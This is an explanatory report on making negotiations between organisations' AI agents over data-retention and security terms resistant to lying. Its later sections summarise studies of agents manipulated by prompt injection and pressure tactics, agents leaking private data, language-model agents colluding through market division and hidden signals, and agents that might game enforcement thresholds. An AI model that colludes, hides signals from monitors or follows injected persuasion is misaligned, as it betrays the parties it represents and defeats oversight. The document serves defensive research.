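Barthe and colleagues built a tool that checks whether a program has a stated incentive property. Such a property compares two runs of the same program, one in which a party reports honestly and one in which it reports something else, and the tool verifies that the honest run is at least as good for that party. They used it to verify auctions and a mediator that suggests actions to many participants. An organisation could run a similar check before letting its agent report to a mediator. It would still need assurance that the mediator is running the verified program, and a proof that covers one party lying alone would not rule out two parties gaining by colluding.

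## Which stated requirements can be verified?

The median rule gave the hospital, the laboratory and the software company no reason to lie about their favourite retention periods, but it failed once the company could invent a requirement. To prevent this, a mediator has to check stated requirements against outside evidence. The amount of evidence available depends on the kind of claim.

| Kind of claim | Example | Possible evidence | What stays uncertain |
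|---|---|---|---|
| Certified fact | The laboratory's staff have passed a privacy course | a credential with the training body's digital signature | whether the training body was careful, and whether the credential is still valid |
| Technical capability | The laboratory's servers encrypt stored files | a test or an inspection | whether the laboratory encrypts every file |
| Legal duty | A regulator forbids copies outside the hospital's building | the text of the regulation | how the regulation applies to these scans |
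| Authority | The hospital's agent may agree to 20 months | a mandate with the hospital's signature | whether the person who signed it had the right to |
| Need or valuation | The hospital can accept at most 14 months | usually only the hospital's own documents | nearly everything |

Confirming that a legal duty exists is easier than settling what it requires. If the hospital cites a real regulation but reads it more strictly than necessary, the laboratory may need a lawyer to object, and two lawyers may disagree.

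### Having is easier to prove than lacking

The laboratory can prove that it has a secure room by showing the room to the hospital's staff, but it has no similar way to prove that it lacks one. Ball and Kattwinkel (2025), in *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design*, explain this with a test that anyone can fail on purpose. They borrow an example from the economist Roger Myerson, in which a good pianist can pass for a bad one but not the reverse. If only organisations with a certain resource can pass the test, a mediator can reserve a benefit for them by giving it to whoever passes. The mediator cannot reserve a benefit for organisations that lack the resource, because the others would fail deliberately to get it.

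Credentials expose a party that overstates what it has, but not one that hides something. If agency 1 claims to own only three of its seven intelligence sources, it can produce genuine evidence for all three, and that evidence doesn't reveal the other four. Similarly, a laboratory can falsely claim that its server supports only weak encryption, then switch off strong encryption so that the server fails every test for it.

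There are exceptions when someone else keeps a complete list. For example, an authority that issues every licence of a certain kind can sign a statement that the laboratory holds none. This doesn't work for intelligence sources, servers or rooms, because an organisation can acquire them without telling anyone.

Sometimes the hospital can avoid the problem by changing what it rewards. If it gives copies of the scans to laboratories that say they have no secure room, a laboratory that has one benefits from hiding it. The hospital could instead give every laboratory the same modest terms and offer richer data to those that provide a secure room. A laboratory would then have a reason to reveal its room, but only if it values the richer data more than the convenience of having its own copies.

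### Rules that work with partial evidence

Evidence often rules out only some lies. Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, studied this case by letting the statements a party can make depend on the truth about that party. They asked when the revelation principle still holds. The principle is that any result a set of rules can achieve can also be achieved by rules that ask the parties for the truth and make honesty their best choice. Economists rely on it because it lets them ignore all the rules under which parties lie.

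*Project selection with partially verifiable information* (2020) attributes the Nested Range Condition to Green and Laffont. The condition requires that if A can pass for B and B can pass for C, then A can also pass for C.

Inspections can easily violate this condition. Suppose that laboratories have low, medium or high security, and that an inspector cannot tell a laboratory from one a level above it. A low laboratory can then pass for medium and a medium one for high, but a low one cannot pass for high. The hospital wants to admit only medium and high laboratories. If it admits laboratories that report "medium" and pass an inspection for that level, medium ones can report truthfully, but low ones can get in with the same report. If it admits only those that pass for high, it gets exactly the group it wants, although every medium laboratory has to overstate its security to get in.

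Ball and Kattwinkel discuss a similar example, adapted from Green and Laffont, and restore honesty by letting the test differ from the claim. A medium-security laboratory truthfully reports its level, and the hospital then gives it the inspection for high security. It passes, whereas a low-security laboratory that also reported medium would fail.

Without such a separation, even finding good rules can be very hard. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) proves that when the revelation principle fails, finding the best rules is, like reconciling three or more policies, intractable in general. Finding them is intractable even when the only possible decisions are to admit or reject.

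*Implementation with partial verification* (Singh and Wittman, 2001) shows that, when payments are possible, partial verification may allow one buyer and one seller to complete every worthwhile trade in cases where private information would otherwise prevent this. The laboratory's offer to pay for copies of the scans is such a trade. Evidence for even part of the hospital's cost might allow some deals that would otherwise fail under the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem.

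A truthful report does not guarantee how a party will act later. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) proves a revelation principle for settings with partial verification, but adds that the principle concerns private information and does not make anyone's actions observable. For example, a laboratory may report truthfully that it needs the scans for 12 months and then fail to delete them.

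### Deciding which claims to check

An alliance does not have the resources to check everything. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) studies a firm whose profits an outside investor can see only through a costly audit. If audits follow a fixed rule, the best contract resembles ordinary debt. The firm pays a fixed sum, and the investor audits it only if it says it cannot pay, to establish how much it can.

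An alliance could treat security terms similarly. It would set a standard retention period of, say, 18 months and require evidence only from parties that wanted an exception. The alliance would then check every invented requirement without ever having to check most members.

Townsend also showed that random audits can do better than fixed ones. When an audit is certain, a liar is clearly worse off than an honest party, so the threat is stronger than it needs to be. The auditor can lower the probability of an audit to the lowest level that still deters lying, and save the cost of the audits it skips. Townsend's examples of random checks are tax audits and government inspections of banks.

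Townsend's contracts depend on payments. *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) rules them out. Suppose the hospital has one place for an outside laboratory in its secure room and wants to give it to the laboratory whose research would help patients most. Every laboratory wants the place and knows more about its own research than the hospital does. In the best arrangement, the hospital names one favoured laboratory and a threshold. It subtracts the cost of a check from what each laboratory claims its research is worth. If no other laboratory's figure exceeds the threshold, the favoured one gets the place without a check. Otherwise, the hospital checks the laboratory with the highest figure and gives it the place only if its claim is true. Exaggeration never helps, because the hospital checks any claim that would take the place from the favoured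 laboratory.

Ben-Porath and colleagues find that a participant is more likely to be the favoured one the more it costs to check. This is a sensible way to save money when awarding a research grant, but with sensitive data it could give unchecked access to the organisation that is hardest to investigate. Their basic model also assumes that the owner would rather give the good to anyone than keep it. They say that the results extend to cases where the owner may prefer to keep it, which is the version a hospital would need.

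*Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (Erlanson and Kleiner, 2019) studies a problem closer to choosing a common policy, in which a group must either adopt a new policy or keep the old one. Each member votes for or against the new policy and may also claim a specific value for it. The mediator gives each vote with no claimed value a default weight and moves each claimed value towards zero by the cost of checking it. It adopts the new policy if the total is positive. It then checks only the decisive claims, those that would change the result if the default weight replaced them.

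Suppose three organisations are deciding whether to share their records of break-ins more widely. In this invented example, a bare vote counts for 10 and a check costs 5.

| Member | Report | Weight | Total if this were a bare vote | Does the mediator check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory A | in favour, worth 40 | +35 | −5 | yes |
| Hospital | against, would lose 30 | −25 | +35 | no |
| Laboratory B | in favour, no figure | +10 | +20 | nothing to check |

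The total is +20, so the mediator adopts wider sharing if laboratory A's claim passes its check. If the claim is false, the mediator keeps the old policy, which is the outcome A wanted to avoid. The hospital's figure could also be wrong, but there is no need to check it because it doesn't affect the result.

All of these models assume that there is a true answer an auditor can find. If no one can check the hospital's claim of 14 months, Erlanson and Kleiner's rule counts it only as a vote. The models were written with investments, grants and mergers in mind, and none of these papers tests its rule on security terms.

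### How large the penalty has to be

A simple condition shows how audits and penalties trade off. Suppose a lie that escapes notice gains a party g more than honesty would. An audit exposes the lie with probability q, and the party then ends up F worse off than if it had been honest. On average, lying changes its result by

(1 − q)g − qF.

Honesty pays when this is zero or less, so the condition is

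qF ≥ (1 − q)g.

This is a simplified version of Townsend's condition, for a party that cares only about its average gain. In the model of three intelligence agencies, agency 1 gained 1.08 when it reported honestly and 0.9 more when it claimed that it could share only one source.

| Probability that an audit exposes the lie | Smallest penalty that deters it | Penalty as a multiple of the honest gain |
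|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 25% | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 8.1 | 7.5 |
| 5% | 17.1 | 15.8 |
| 1% | 89.1 | 82.5 |

If the other agencies can only cancel the deal, F is the 1.08 that agency 1 would have gained. The probability of exposure then has to be at least 0.9 / 1.98, or about 45 per cent. Few alliances could investigate nearly half of the requirements their members state.

A bond can raise the penalty. At a 10 per cent chance of exposure, a caught agency would lose the deal and also have to forfeit a deposit of 7.02, which is 6.5 times what the deal was worth to it. A large company might manage to lock up that much, but a small clinic might have to stay out, even if it is honest.

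Excluding a party from later deals adds to the penalty without tying up money, but it deters much less in short-lived alliances. It also requires a way to recognise a party that returns under a new name.

A contract can make a false statement a breach that entitles the other parties to damages, but damages usually cover only their loss. The other two agencies lose a total of 2.0 from Agency 1's lie. If Agency 1 keeps its extra 0.9 and pays 2.0 whenever they discover the lie, it still profits on average unless they discover at least 45 per cent of such lies. The parties can't always set much higher damages in the contract, because courts in common-law countries generally refuse to enforce a penalty out of all proportion to the interest it protects. Paying the hospital damages also wouldn't make patients' leaked scans private again.

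When the penalty for lying cannot be increased, the mediator can reduce the gain from lying. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017), in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, studied competition for a prize when a winner whose claim proves false faces only a limited penalty. With few competitors, the best rule gives the prize to the competitor with the highest claim but restricts how high and how low claims can go. An alliance could similarly refuse to consider any claimed retention limit below 12 months without proof of a legal duty.

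Real audits also make mistakes. If an audit recognises a lie with probability s and wrongly condemns an honest party with probability e, and q is now the probability of an audit, the condition becomes

q(s − e)F ≥ (1 − qs)g.

With q at 10 per cent, s at 80 per cent and e at 10 per cent, the penalty for agency 1 has to rise from 8.1 to 11.8. An honest agency would then lose an average of 0.12 to false findings, or 11 per cent of its gain. Townsend observes that severe enough penalties could make audits almost unnecessary, but he assumes that audits are always right. If audits can be wrong, an alliance that relies on rare audits and very large penalties will sometimes ruin an honest member.

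Collusion can make detection easier if the colluders share the risk of being caught. When agencies 1 and 3 each claimed a limit of one source, they gained 0.86 more together than by being honest. If the mediator audits each agency independently with a 10 per cent probability, there is a 19 per cent chance that it audits at least one. If both are penalised whenever either is caught, a combined penalty of about 3.7 is enough to deter them. Penalising both requires evidence that they acted together, because agency 3 might have been honest while agency 1 lied.

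### Exchanging credentials a few at a time

Engineers have developed automated trust negotiation to verify certified facts. Two strangers gradually show each other credentials until they trust each other enough for one to give the other access to a protected resource. A patient's software might refuse to release a medical history until the other agent proves that it belongs to a doctor.

A problem arises when the list of required credentials is itself sensitive. Koshutanski and Massacci (2008), in *Interactive Access Control for Autonomic Systems*, use an example about a clinic that puts patient records online. Alice's record opens for anyone with her patient ID. It also opens for a licensed social worker who has a release signed by Alice. A stranger who learned about the social-worker route might infer that Alice has mental or emotional problems. The clinic's server therefore keeps one policy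 for granting access and another for what it may ask for, and works as follows:

1. The client requests the record and sends some credentials.
2. The server checks whether these satisfy the access policy.
3. If they don't, the server works out which missing credentials would, using only those that the disclosure policy lets it mention to this client.
4. The client supplies the credentials or declines, and the server decides again.

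The server will tell anyone that a patient ID would open the record. It mentions the social worker's licence and the release only to a client who has already shown that they work at the clinic. Koshutanski and Massacci built a working version and analysed how it responds to both malicious and cooperative clients.

Each credential proves that an issuer vouched for a fact about whoever holds the matching key, but the issuer may have been wrong. Similarly, a signature on P3P's false privacy codes would have shown only who sent them. The server's demand for a credential is also a stated requirement, and the exchange gives the client no evidence that the server needs what it asks for. *Privacy-Preserving Trust Management Mechanisms from Private Matching Schemes* (Farràs, Domingo-Ferrer and Blanco-Justicia, 2013) cites a European survey in which 43 per cent of respondents said that online services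 had asked them for more personal information than necessary. The survey measures what people believed, but it suggests that excessive requests are common.

### Proving that an agent may act for its party

The laboratory also needs to know that the agent offering it 20 months represents the hospital. *MAGIQ* (Avizeh, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) provides a design for this with AI agents. A certificate authority certifies the hospital's signing key, and the hospital uses that key to certify its agent's key. The hospital also signs limits on which agents its agent may contact, how many sessions it may hold, how many messages it may send and how long it may work on a task.

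The design enforces the message limit with a hash chain. A hash function turns any input into a short fingerprint from which nobody can practically recover the input. The agent starts with a secret value and applies the function n times, and the hospital signs the last result. With each message, the agent reveals the value one step further back in the chain, and the receiver can check it by hashing it and comparing the result with the value it already has. After n messages, the agent has no values left to reveal. Every message also carries cryptographic evidence of which agent sent it, so the hospital couldn't later deny that its agent had offered 20 months.

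Avizeh and colleagues prove mathematically that the design is secure. They also compared its overhead with that of SAGA, an earlier system with simpler limits, and judged it practical. They say A2A and MCP do not enforce such policies.

These proofs assume that the agents' owners are trustworthy but that the agents may not be. They therefore cover protecting the hospital from a rogue agent and the laboratory from an impostor, but not protecting the laboratory from a hospital that tells its agent to lie. The limits also restrict the number of messages but not their content, so an agent can still agree to 30 months in a single message.

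A mandate could limit the terms themselves, for example by authorising the agent to accept at most 24 months. The laboratory could then reject any agreement outside the mandate. But if the agent showed the mandate to prove its authority, it would reveal the number it is supposed to keep secret.

### Attestation, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A commitment lets a party fix a statement now and reveal it later. The hospital hashes its limit together with a long random number and sends the result to the laboratory, which can't work out the limit from the hash. When the hospital later reveals both numbers, the laboratory hashes them again to check whether the limit has changed. This check can't show whether the limit was true, since the hospital could have committed to 14 months or 24 regardless of its real limit.

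Commitments help against requirements that a party invents during a negotiation. If the hospital cites an internal ban on outside copies, a dated commitment can show that the ban existed before the negotiation. However, the hospital might commit to dozens of policies and reveal only the useful one. The alliance could prevent this by accepting only one commitment from each member, covering its complete rulebook. A Merkle tree, which hashes a list in pairs until one value remains, lets the member later prove that a particular rule was in the rulebook without revealing the others.

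A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing why. A standard example proves that someone knows a secret number x behind a public number y = gˣ, where all the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime. The prover and the verifier proceed like this:

1. The prover picks a random number r and sends t = gʳ.
2. The verifier replies with a random challenge c.
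3. The prover sends s = r + cx.
4. The verifier checks that gˢ = t × yᶜ.

The check works because g raised to the power r + cx equals gʳ × (gˣ)ᶜ. A prover who doesn't know x can prepare a convincing answer to one challenge in advance, but has almost no chance of guessing which of the many possible challenges will come. The random r hides x in the answer.

More elaborate proofs apply the same idea to statements such as "the number in this commitment is at least 20". The hospital's agent could use one to prove that an offer of 20 months is within its signed mandate, without revealing that the mandate goes up to 24. The laboratory would know that the agreement is valid without learning how many more months it could have obtained.

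Zero-knowledge proofs suit small calculations on numbers and credentials. Proving that a large language model followed its instructions would involve a calculation with billions of steps, and Schroeder de Witt noted in 2025 that these proofs do not yet scale to the most capable models.

Hardware attestation relies on a chip containing a private key that the manufacturer installs and the computer's owner cannot read. When a program starts, the chip computes the program's fingerprint. To prevent reuse of an old answer, the other side sends a new random number, which the chip signs together with the fingerprint. The other side then checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprint with that of a program it has inspected.

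Attestation can show that a genuine chip is running a particular program, provided that nobody has extracted the chip's key. The laboratory could use it to prove that one server runs software which encrypts every file. It would not prove that the laboratory has no second server with unencrypted copies, which is again the problem of proving an absence. With AI agents, the hospital could prove that its negotiator is a model known for honesty. If a staff member enters 14 months as the limit, however, the model will report 14, whether or not that is the true limit. Avizeh and colleagues likewise assume that trusted hardware protects the software that signs for an agent's owner. This keeps intruders out of the software, but the owner can still enter anything.

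### Finding a common policy without revealing the rest

Ordinary policy reconciliation requires the parties to show their policies to each other or to a mediator. *Distributed Privacy-Preserving Policy Reconciliation* (Meyer, Wetzel and Ioannidis, 2007) introduced protocols that let organisations find a common policy rule that maximises their preferences without revealing what they need to keep private.

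Farràs and colleagues describe a later protocol for a related task, in which a client and a server agree on which credentials to exchange. It uses encryption that lets people calculate with numbers without decrypting them. Suppose the hospital and the laboratory have numbered all the possible policies. The hospital accepts policies 3 and 5, and the laboratory accepts 5 and 8.

1. The hospital writes a polynomial that equals zero exactly at its own policies: p(x) = (x − 3)(x − 5) = x² − 8x + 15.
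2. It encrypts the coefficients 1, −8 and 15 and sends them to the laboratory.
3. For each policy b that it accepts, the laboratory picks a random number r, calculates r × p(b) + b in encrypted form, and sends back the result.
4. The hospital decrypts the answers. For policy 5, p(5) is 0, so the answer is 5. For policy 8, p(8) is 15, so the answer is 15r + 8, which looks like a random number.

The hospital learns that both sides accept policy 5 and that the laboratory accepts one other policy, but not which one. Until the hospital tells it the result, the laboratory learns only how many policies the hospital listed. In the version by Farràs and colleagues, the server can also attach to each option the credentials it would show in return.

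This protocol is secure only if both sides follow its steps. A dishonest hospital could send a polynomial whose coefficients are all zero. Every answer would then decrypt to one of the laboratory's policies, so the hospital would learn the whole list. Stronger protocols, designed for parties that may break the rules, can prevent this attack.

Even the strongest protocol cannot verify that a party's list is true. Cryptographers consider such a protocol secure if it does as well as a trustworthy person who collects the lists, computes the answer and reveals nothing else, but a party can lie to that person too. If the hospital lists only periods up to 14 months, the protocol will correctly find the overlap between 12 and 14 months, and the hospital will have gained as much as it would have by lying in an open negotiation. It could also list policies that it would never accept, to see which ones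 the laboratory allows. The parties can make such probing harder by limiting the length of the lists and the number of attempts.

Secrecy does take away some of the information that makes lying profitable. Suppose the laboratory honestly reports its minimum, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 24 months, and the rule picks the midpoint between that minimum and the hospital's claimed limit. With an honest claim of 24, the hospital gets a period that is on average 6 months shorter than its limit. If it can see the laboratory's minimum first, it can claim a limit just above that minimum and gain about 12 months on average. If it can't see the minimum and claims a limit of L, its average gain, counting failed talks as zero, is

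L − L²/32,

which is largest at L = 16. The hospital then gains 8 months on average, so secrecy has cut the profit from lying from 6 months to 2. The hospital still has a reason to lie, though, and a third of the negotiations now fail because the laboratory needs more than 16 months. The protection may also last for only one negotiation. If the hospital claims 16 and the result is 14, it can work out that the laboratory's minimum is 12.

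The same secrecy makes lies harder to detect. In an open negotiation, the laboratory might hear that a regulator forbids outside copies and ask to see the regulation. In a private one, it sees only that no policy allowing outside copies came up, so it doesn't know there was a claim to question. Two laboratories also couldn't compare the hospital's claims and discover that it had claimed a limit of 14 months with one and 20 with the other.

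A protocol could accept only inputs signed by an outside authority. This would stop the laboratory from claiming a security certificate it never earned, but a party could still leave out an option, since no authority signs a list of everything a hospital would accept.

The parties could instead commit to their inputs before the private calculation and let an auditor open some at random, with a penalty that satisfies the deterrence condition. The auditor would need something to compare the inputs with. Software agents offer evidence that human negotiators often don't, because a party has to give its agent a limit. If the hospital's signed instructions set the limit at 24 months and its input was 14, the auditor has found the lie. If the hospital also writes 14 into the instructions, the auditor finds nothing, but the agent will now walk away from a laboratory that needs 15. The hospital can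 avoid that loss only by overruling its agent and reopening the talks, so the audit would also have to cover agreements that people reach after their agents have failed.

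## What limits and records around the agents reduce the risk?

No audit can reliably show whether the hospital needs the laboratory to delete the scans within 14 months. The parties can still limit what their agents read, disclose and sign, and these limits work even if nobody knows what each party needs. Researchers have tested such limits on travel bookings, insurance, software projects and simulated markets. None of the tests below had agents negotiating a security policy, so they are indirect evidence.

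One proposed concession can show where each safeguard acts. The draft policy lets the laboratory keep the scans for 18 months and bans it from passing them on. The laboratory's agent asks for two changes:

| Term | Draft policy | Laboratory's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion date | 18 months | 12 months |
| Transfer to other companies | none | one imaging company |

The agent adds that the project will lose its funding on Friday without this change and that other hospitals have already agreed to it. It asks why the hospital wants the ban and how long the hospital could let the laboratory keep the scans. The hospital's agent might accept the change because it would get an earlier deletion date in return.

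### Turning free text into fixed fields

A filter can pass only the two proposed changes from the laboratory agent's message to the hospital's agent. It drops the deadline, the claim about other hospitals and any commands hidden in the text, which protects against persuasion and prompt injection.

Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025), in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, built a filter for an assistant that deals with outside agents on a user's behalf. In the current version, a language model translates each incoming message into a fixed list of fields, and an ordinary program rejects any field or type of value that is not on the list. In one example, an outside agent used urgency and promises of high returns to push a property $35,000 over the user's budget. The assistant received only plain facts, such as the property type, price and number of bedrooms, and asked for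 cheaper options.

Attempts to make a GPT-5 assistant act against its user's interests succeeded 60.4 per cent of the time without this filter and a second one for outgoing data, and 3.4 per cent of the time with both. About three-quarters of the attempts that still succeeded offered a valid item that the user did not need, such as an insurance add-on. The laboratory's request also passes the filter because a transfer to a named company is a valid term, so the hospital's agent still has to judge it.

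The filter doesn't detect lies either. If the laboratory enters a false purpose in the right field, the filter lets it through. Abdelnabi and colleagues concede that their filter may make lies harder for the assistant to notice, because it removes the pushy tone that could have made the assistant suspicious. They suggest checking values against trusted outside sources.

Another option is to ban free text. *LLM-X* (Lorenzoni, Alencar and Cowan, 2026) describes an exchange in which agents send only fixed message types, such as a call for proposals, an offer or an acceptance. A gateway checks the format of each message before delivering it. In two-minute tests, the average delay rose from 1–3 milliseconds with five agents to 5–7 milliseconds with twelve. The tests show that format checks are fast, but not that they make a negotiation safer, because the agents were simple scripts and nobody attacked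 the system.

The main drawback of a fixed format is that it excludes unusual but legitimate terms. The hospital might want the laboratory to delete a scan within a week if the patient withdraws consent, but a form with a single field for the deletion date has no place for that condition. A free-text field would allow it but would also let persuasive language back in. Abdelnabi and colleagues say their filter works best in areas such as travel, where designers can list most of the possible terms in advance. Security policies are already machine-readable, which helps, but terms such as the permitted purpose are harder to list. People could settle any terms that do not fit the format and leave the rest to the agents.

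Another way to disrupt covert signals between colluding agents is to have a program reword each message, so that a signal hidden in the exact wording is less likely to survive. Schroeder de Witt reports a test in which agents building software together fully passed 15 of 40 attempts with their original messages, but only 4 and 3 of 40 in the two conditions with rewriting. Hidden channels remained open anyway. Rewording could also damage a policy, for example by changing "within 12 months" to "after about 12 months", which imposes a different duty. Fixed fields at least preserve numbers and names exactly.

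### Limiting what the agent can disclose

The laboratory's agent also asked two questions, and truthful answers would reveal that a contractor once leaked the hospital's data and that the hospital could accept 24 months. A filter between the hospital's files and its agent can withhold both facts, so the agent can't reveal them however the laboratory asks. Abdelnabi and colleagues designed a filter for outgoing data that follows rules learned from earlier simulations. It never receives the outside agent's messages, so they can't influence it.

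In the original 2025 test, an assistant running GPT-4o planned trips for four invented users while an outside travel agent tried to extract private data. One version of the assistant had extra rules against disclosure in its instructions. Another had two filters, one that reduced the user's data to what the task required and one that reviewed the assistant's decisions and could make it try again.

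| Data the travel agent wanted | No protection | Rules in the instructions | Two filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health records | 70% | 35% | 0% |
| Past purchases | 42% | 32% | 2% |
| Earlier travel | 42% | 15% | 0% |
| Code for a booked hotel | 30% | 25% | 0% |
| Diary appointments | 25% | 10% | 0% |

The paper summarises this as a fall from 70 per cent to less than 2 per cent, but the two figures are for different kinds of data. Its design also had a third filter, for incoming messages, which was not part of this comparison. Each figure comes from 40 runs, and another language model judged whether data had leaked. Even with no leaks in 40 runs, the true rate could be about 7 per cent.

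The current version has only the filters for incoming and outgoing messages. The researchers tested it with 864 attacks in travel, property and insurance. With GPT-5, the success rate of privacy attacks fell from 84.7 to 10.2 per cent. Many of the remaining leaks gave the right kind of information in too much detail, such as "rock climbing and scuba diving" instead of "high-risk adventure activities".

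Part of the benefit comes from giving less detailed answers. In a set of travel attacks, privacy attacks succeeded 67.3 per cent of the time against a filter that either passed an item in full or blocked it, and 5.5 per cent of the time against the researchers' design. The difference was smaller for data that the task partly needed, where the rates were 76.2 and 23.8 per cent. A hospital's agent could likewise say that the ban follows from a risk assessment without mentioning the contractor.

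Each filter adds a call to a language model on every turn. Several coarse facts can also identify a person when combined, and an agent's decisions can reveal information that its messages leave out. If the hospital's agent accepts 24 months and refuses 25, the laboratory has learned the limit. The hospital could give its agent a target of 18 months and store the real limit elsewhere. The agent couldn't leak a number it didn't have, but it would have to ask before accepting 20 months.

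### Minimum terms that the agent cannot change

If the hospital's agent wrongly decides to accept a proposal, a separate program can still stop the agreement. The program holds the hospital's signing key and its list of minimum terms, and the agent can change neither. It works like this:

1. The agent submits the complete policy that it wants to accept.
2. The program compares every term with the list and ignores the agent's explanation.
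3. It signs the policy if every term complies, rejects it if a term breaks a fixed minimum, and forwards it to a person if a term needs approval.

The hospital's list has two fixed minimums. The laboratory must delete the scans within 24 months, and no other company may receive scans with patients' names. Any other transfer needs approval. The laboratory's proposal does not specify whether the imaging company would get the names, so the program rejects it. The laboratory's agent then resubmits it with a field that limits the transfer to scans without names. The hospital can enforce this limit by removing the names before sending any scans. The proposal now meets both minimums and goes to a person for approval.

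A program that compared the price with the budget would have stopped every overspending buyer in the price experiments by Zhu and colleagues. In *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, Bhatia and Neuman (2026) describe broad agreement that a model should not authorise its own actions, and they say the idea of a separate program that controls all access dates from the 1970s.

They also explain that whether an action follows the rules has a definite answer, but such a program can only estimate whether the action is what the user wanted, because nobody can check it against the user's mind. They therefore object to the name of Verifiable Intent, a 2026 standard from Mastercard and Google that ties an agent's purchases to a person's authorisation. The standard can bind the amount, the merchant and the time, but its name suggests that it also proves the purchase was what the person meant.

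The hospital's program similarly cannot determine whether the transfer is a good deal. As with minimum key sizes in TLS, the agent can still concede everything above the minimum. The hospital also has to think of each minimum in advance and keep the list up to date.

### Asking a person before relaxing a requirement

The proposal goes to the hospital's security officer. Human approval is for requirements that the hospital might sensibly relax but that an agent should not relax alone. The request should state that a second company would receive the scans, that the laboratory would delete its copies six months earlier, and that the hospital may be unable to recover what the company receives. It should present the laboratory's reasons separately, as unverified claims.

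Asking for approval takes the officer's time and attention. Bhatia and Neuman cite research showing that people do not reliably heed computer security warnings, a problem known as warning fatigue. They warn that an agent that asks too often teaches people to approve without thinking. One risk that Reid and colleagues list for systems with many agents is that oversight becomes overloaded faster than people can intervene.

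The hospital therefore needs a rule for when to ask. If p is the probability that the agent's decision is wrong, L is the resulting loss and c is the cost of interrupting the officer, asking is worthwhile when

p × L > c.

Suppose interrupting a person to ask about a decision costs $30. If a one-month change to a deletion date has a 10 per cent chance of being a $200 mistake, the expected loss is $20, which is less than the cost of asking, so the agent should decide for itself. If a transfer has a 2 per cent chance of being a $50,000 mistake, the expected loss is $1,000, so the agent should ask.

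In practice, the hospital would have trouble estimating p and L. Bhatia and Neuman recommend basing the threshold mainly on whether someone can undo the action. By that rule, the transfer needs approval because the hospital cannot make the company forget what it has seen. Their paper argues for this without an experiment, so it does not show how well people would review such requests. In this example, the officer allows the transfer to the one named company.

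### An independent mediator with enforceable rules

The measures described so far help the hospital protect itself, but they do little to stop the laboratory's agent from lying or colluding with another laboratory's agent. Stopping that requires rules that all the organisations accept, which a mediator with no stake in the outcome could apply. For instance, the mediator might notice that several laboratories have demanded the same transfer for the same unsupported reason.

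Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested how much enforcement adds to a written rule. In a simulated market, two firms run by language models repeatedly chose how much to produce of two products. They could not send each other messages, but they could collude by dividing the market so that each dominated one product. The researchers compared three conditions:

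- No rules: the agents simply tried to maximise profit.
- A written ban: each agent's instructions prohibited collusion and market division.
- Enforced rules: an outside program monitored production and market shares and imposed penalties from a published list.

The penalties began with a warning and rose to fines of 35, 75 and 100 per cent of a round's profit. The program could also suspend a firm, and firms that returned to normal competition could get relief from their fines. The agents received a notice of their current status every round.

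| Result over 90 runs per condition | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average rating, from 0 (none) to 4 (severe) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

The written ban had no reliable effect on collusion, but enforcement reduced it in all six combinations of models. The program still had to issue a warning or penalty in 81 of the 90 runs, so publishing the penalties was rarely enough to make firms follow the rules from the start.

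The program penalised specialisation and market concentration, and the researchers used the same two features to rate collusion, so the agents could lower their rating by avoiding the penalised patterns without competing harder. Average total profit was 16 per cent lower with enforcement than without rules, which is consistent with stronger competition, but the fines also reduced profits. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that fixed thresholds could encourage agents to game the rules.

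Market shares are also easier to monitor than security requirements. A mediator that automatically fined any two laboratories for refusing encryption would sometimes punish honest ones.

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication by October 2026, and related experiments give mixed results. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), researchers told GPT-5-mini agents in a pricing game to avoid collusion, without explaining how. Prices fell almost to cost, below the level that ordinary competition would produce. In *Institutional AI*, the written ban raised GPT-5 Mini's average collusion rating from 2.93 to 3.60. The two studies used different games and instructions. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes that, in earlier research, seemingly harmless changes in wording affected how much agents colluded. An organisation would therefore have to test its own instructions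 before relying on them.

Penalties can also fail to prevent collusion. In *Sticky Collusion* (2026), agents that had earned rewards for colluding lost 10 points each time they accepted something without the complete log. The three models still colluded at rates of 66, 100 and 98 per cent, compared with 83, 100 and 100 per cent without the penalty. The agents were still receiving the reward, and nobody had explained the penalty to them. This may be why the result differs from *Institutional AI*, where agents received notices explaining what the program was monitoring and how they could recover. A mediator should probably explain the penalties it imposes.

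An independent mediator also has to be trustworthy, since it may see every party's confidential requirements. The design in *Institutional AI* limits the mediator's discretion. The rules are public, and the enforcement program logs each action and can impose only the penalties listed in the rules. This makes a biased decision easier to detect, but it doesn't stop the mediator from leaking those requirements.

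### Different models for opposing parties

*Institutional AI* gives little evidence that requiring the hospital and the laboratory to use different models would make it harder for their agents to coordinate. Without rules, the average collusion rating was 2.98 for pairs running the same model and 3.22 for mixed pairs, and enforcement worked about equally well for both.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* found that differences between agents weakened price collusion in some cases. However, pairing a larger model with a smaller one could strengthen it, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. The effect depends on how the models differ, so a rule that only required two different models could fail to reduce collusion.

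Such a rule would also require the parties to disclose which models they use, and one of them might have to accept a weaker agent. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, weaker sellers gave larger discounts. The hospital could instead use a second, different model to review its own agent's decisions, which would provide some of the benefit of variety without these drawbacks. If this model reviewed the transfer request before it reached the officer, it might catch a mistake that another copy of the agent's model would repeat.

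### Records for a later dispute

After the officer approves the transfer, the hospital's program signs the policy. A useful record would include the original proposal, the fields the filter extracted from it, the result of the check against the minimum terms, the officer's approval and the signed policy. Each entry can contain a hash of the previous one, so nobody can alter an old entry without breaking its link to the next. The log in *Institutional AI* links each penalty to its evidence and to a fingerprint of the rules in force.

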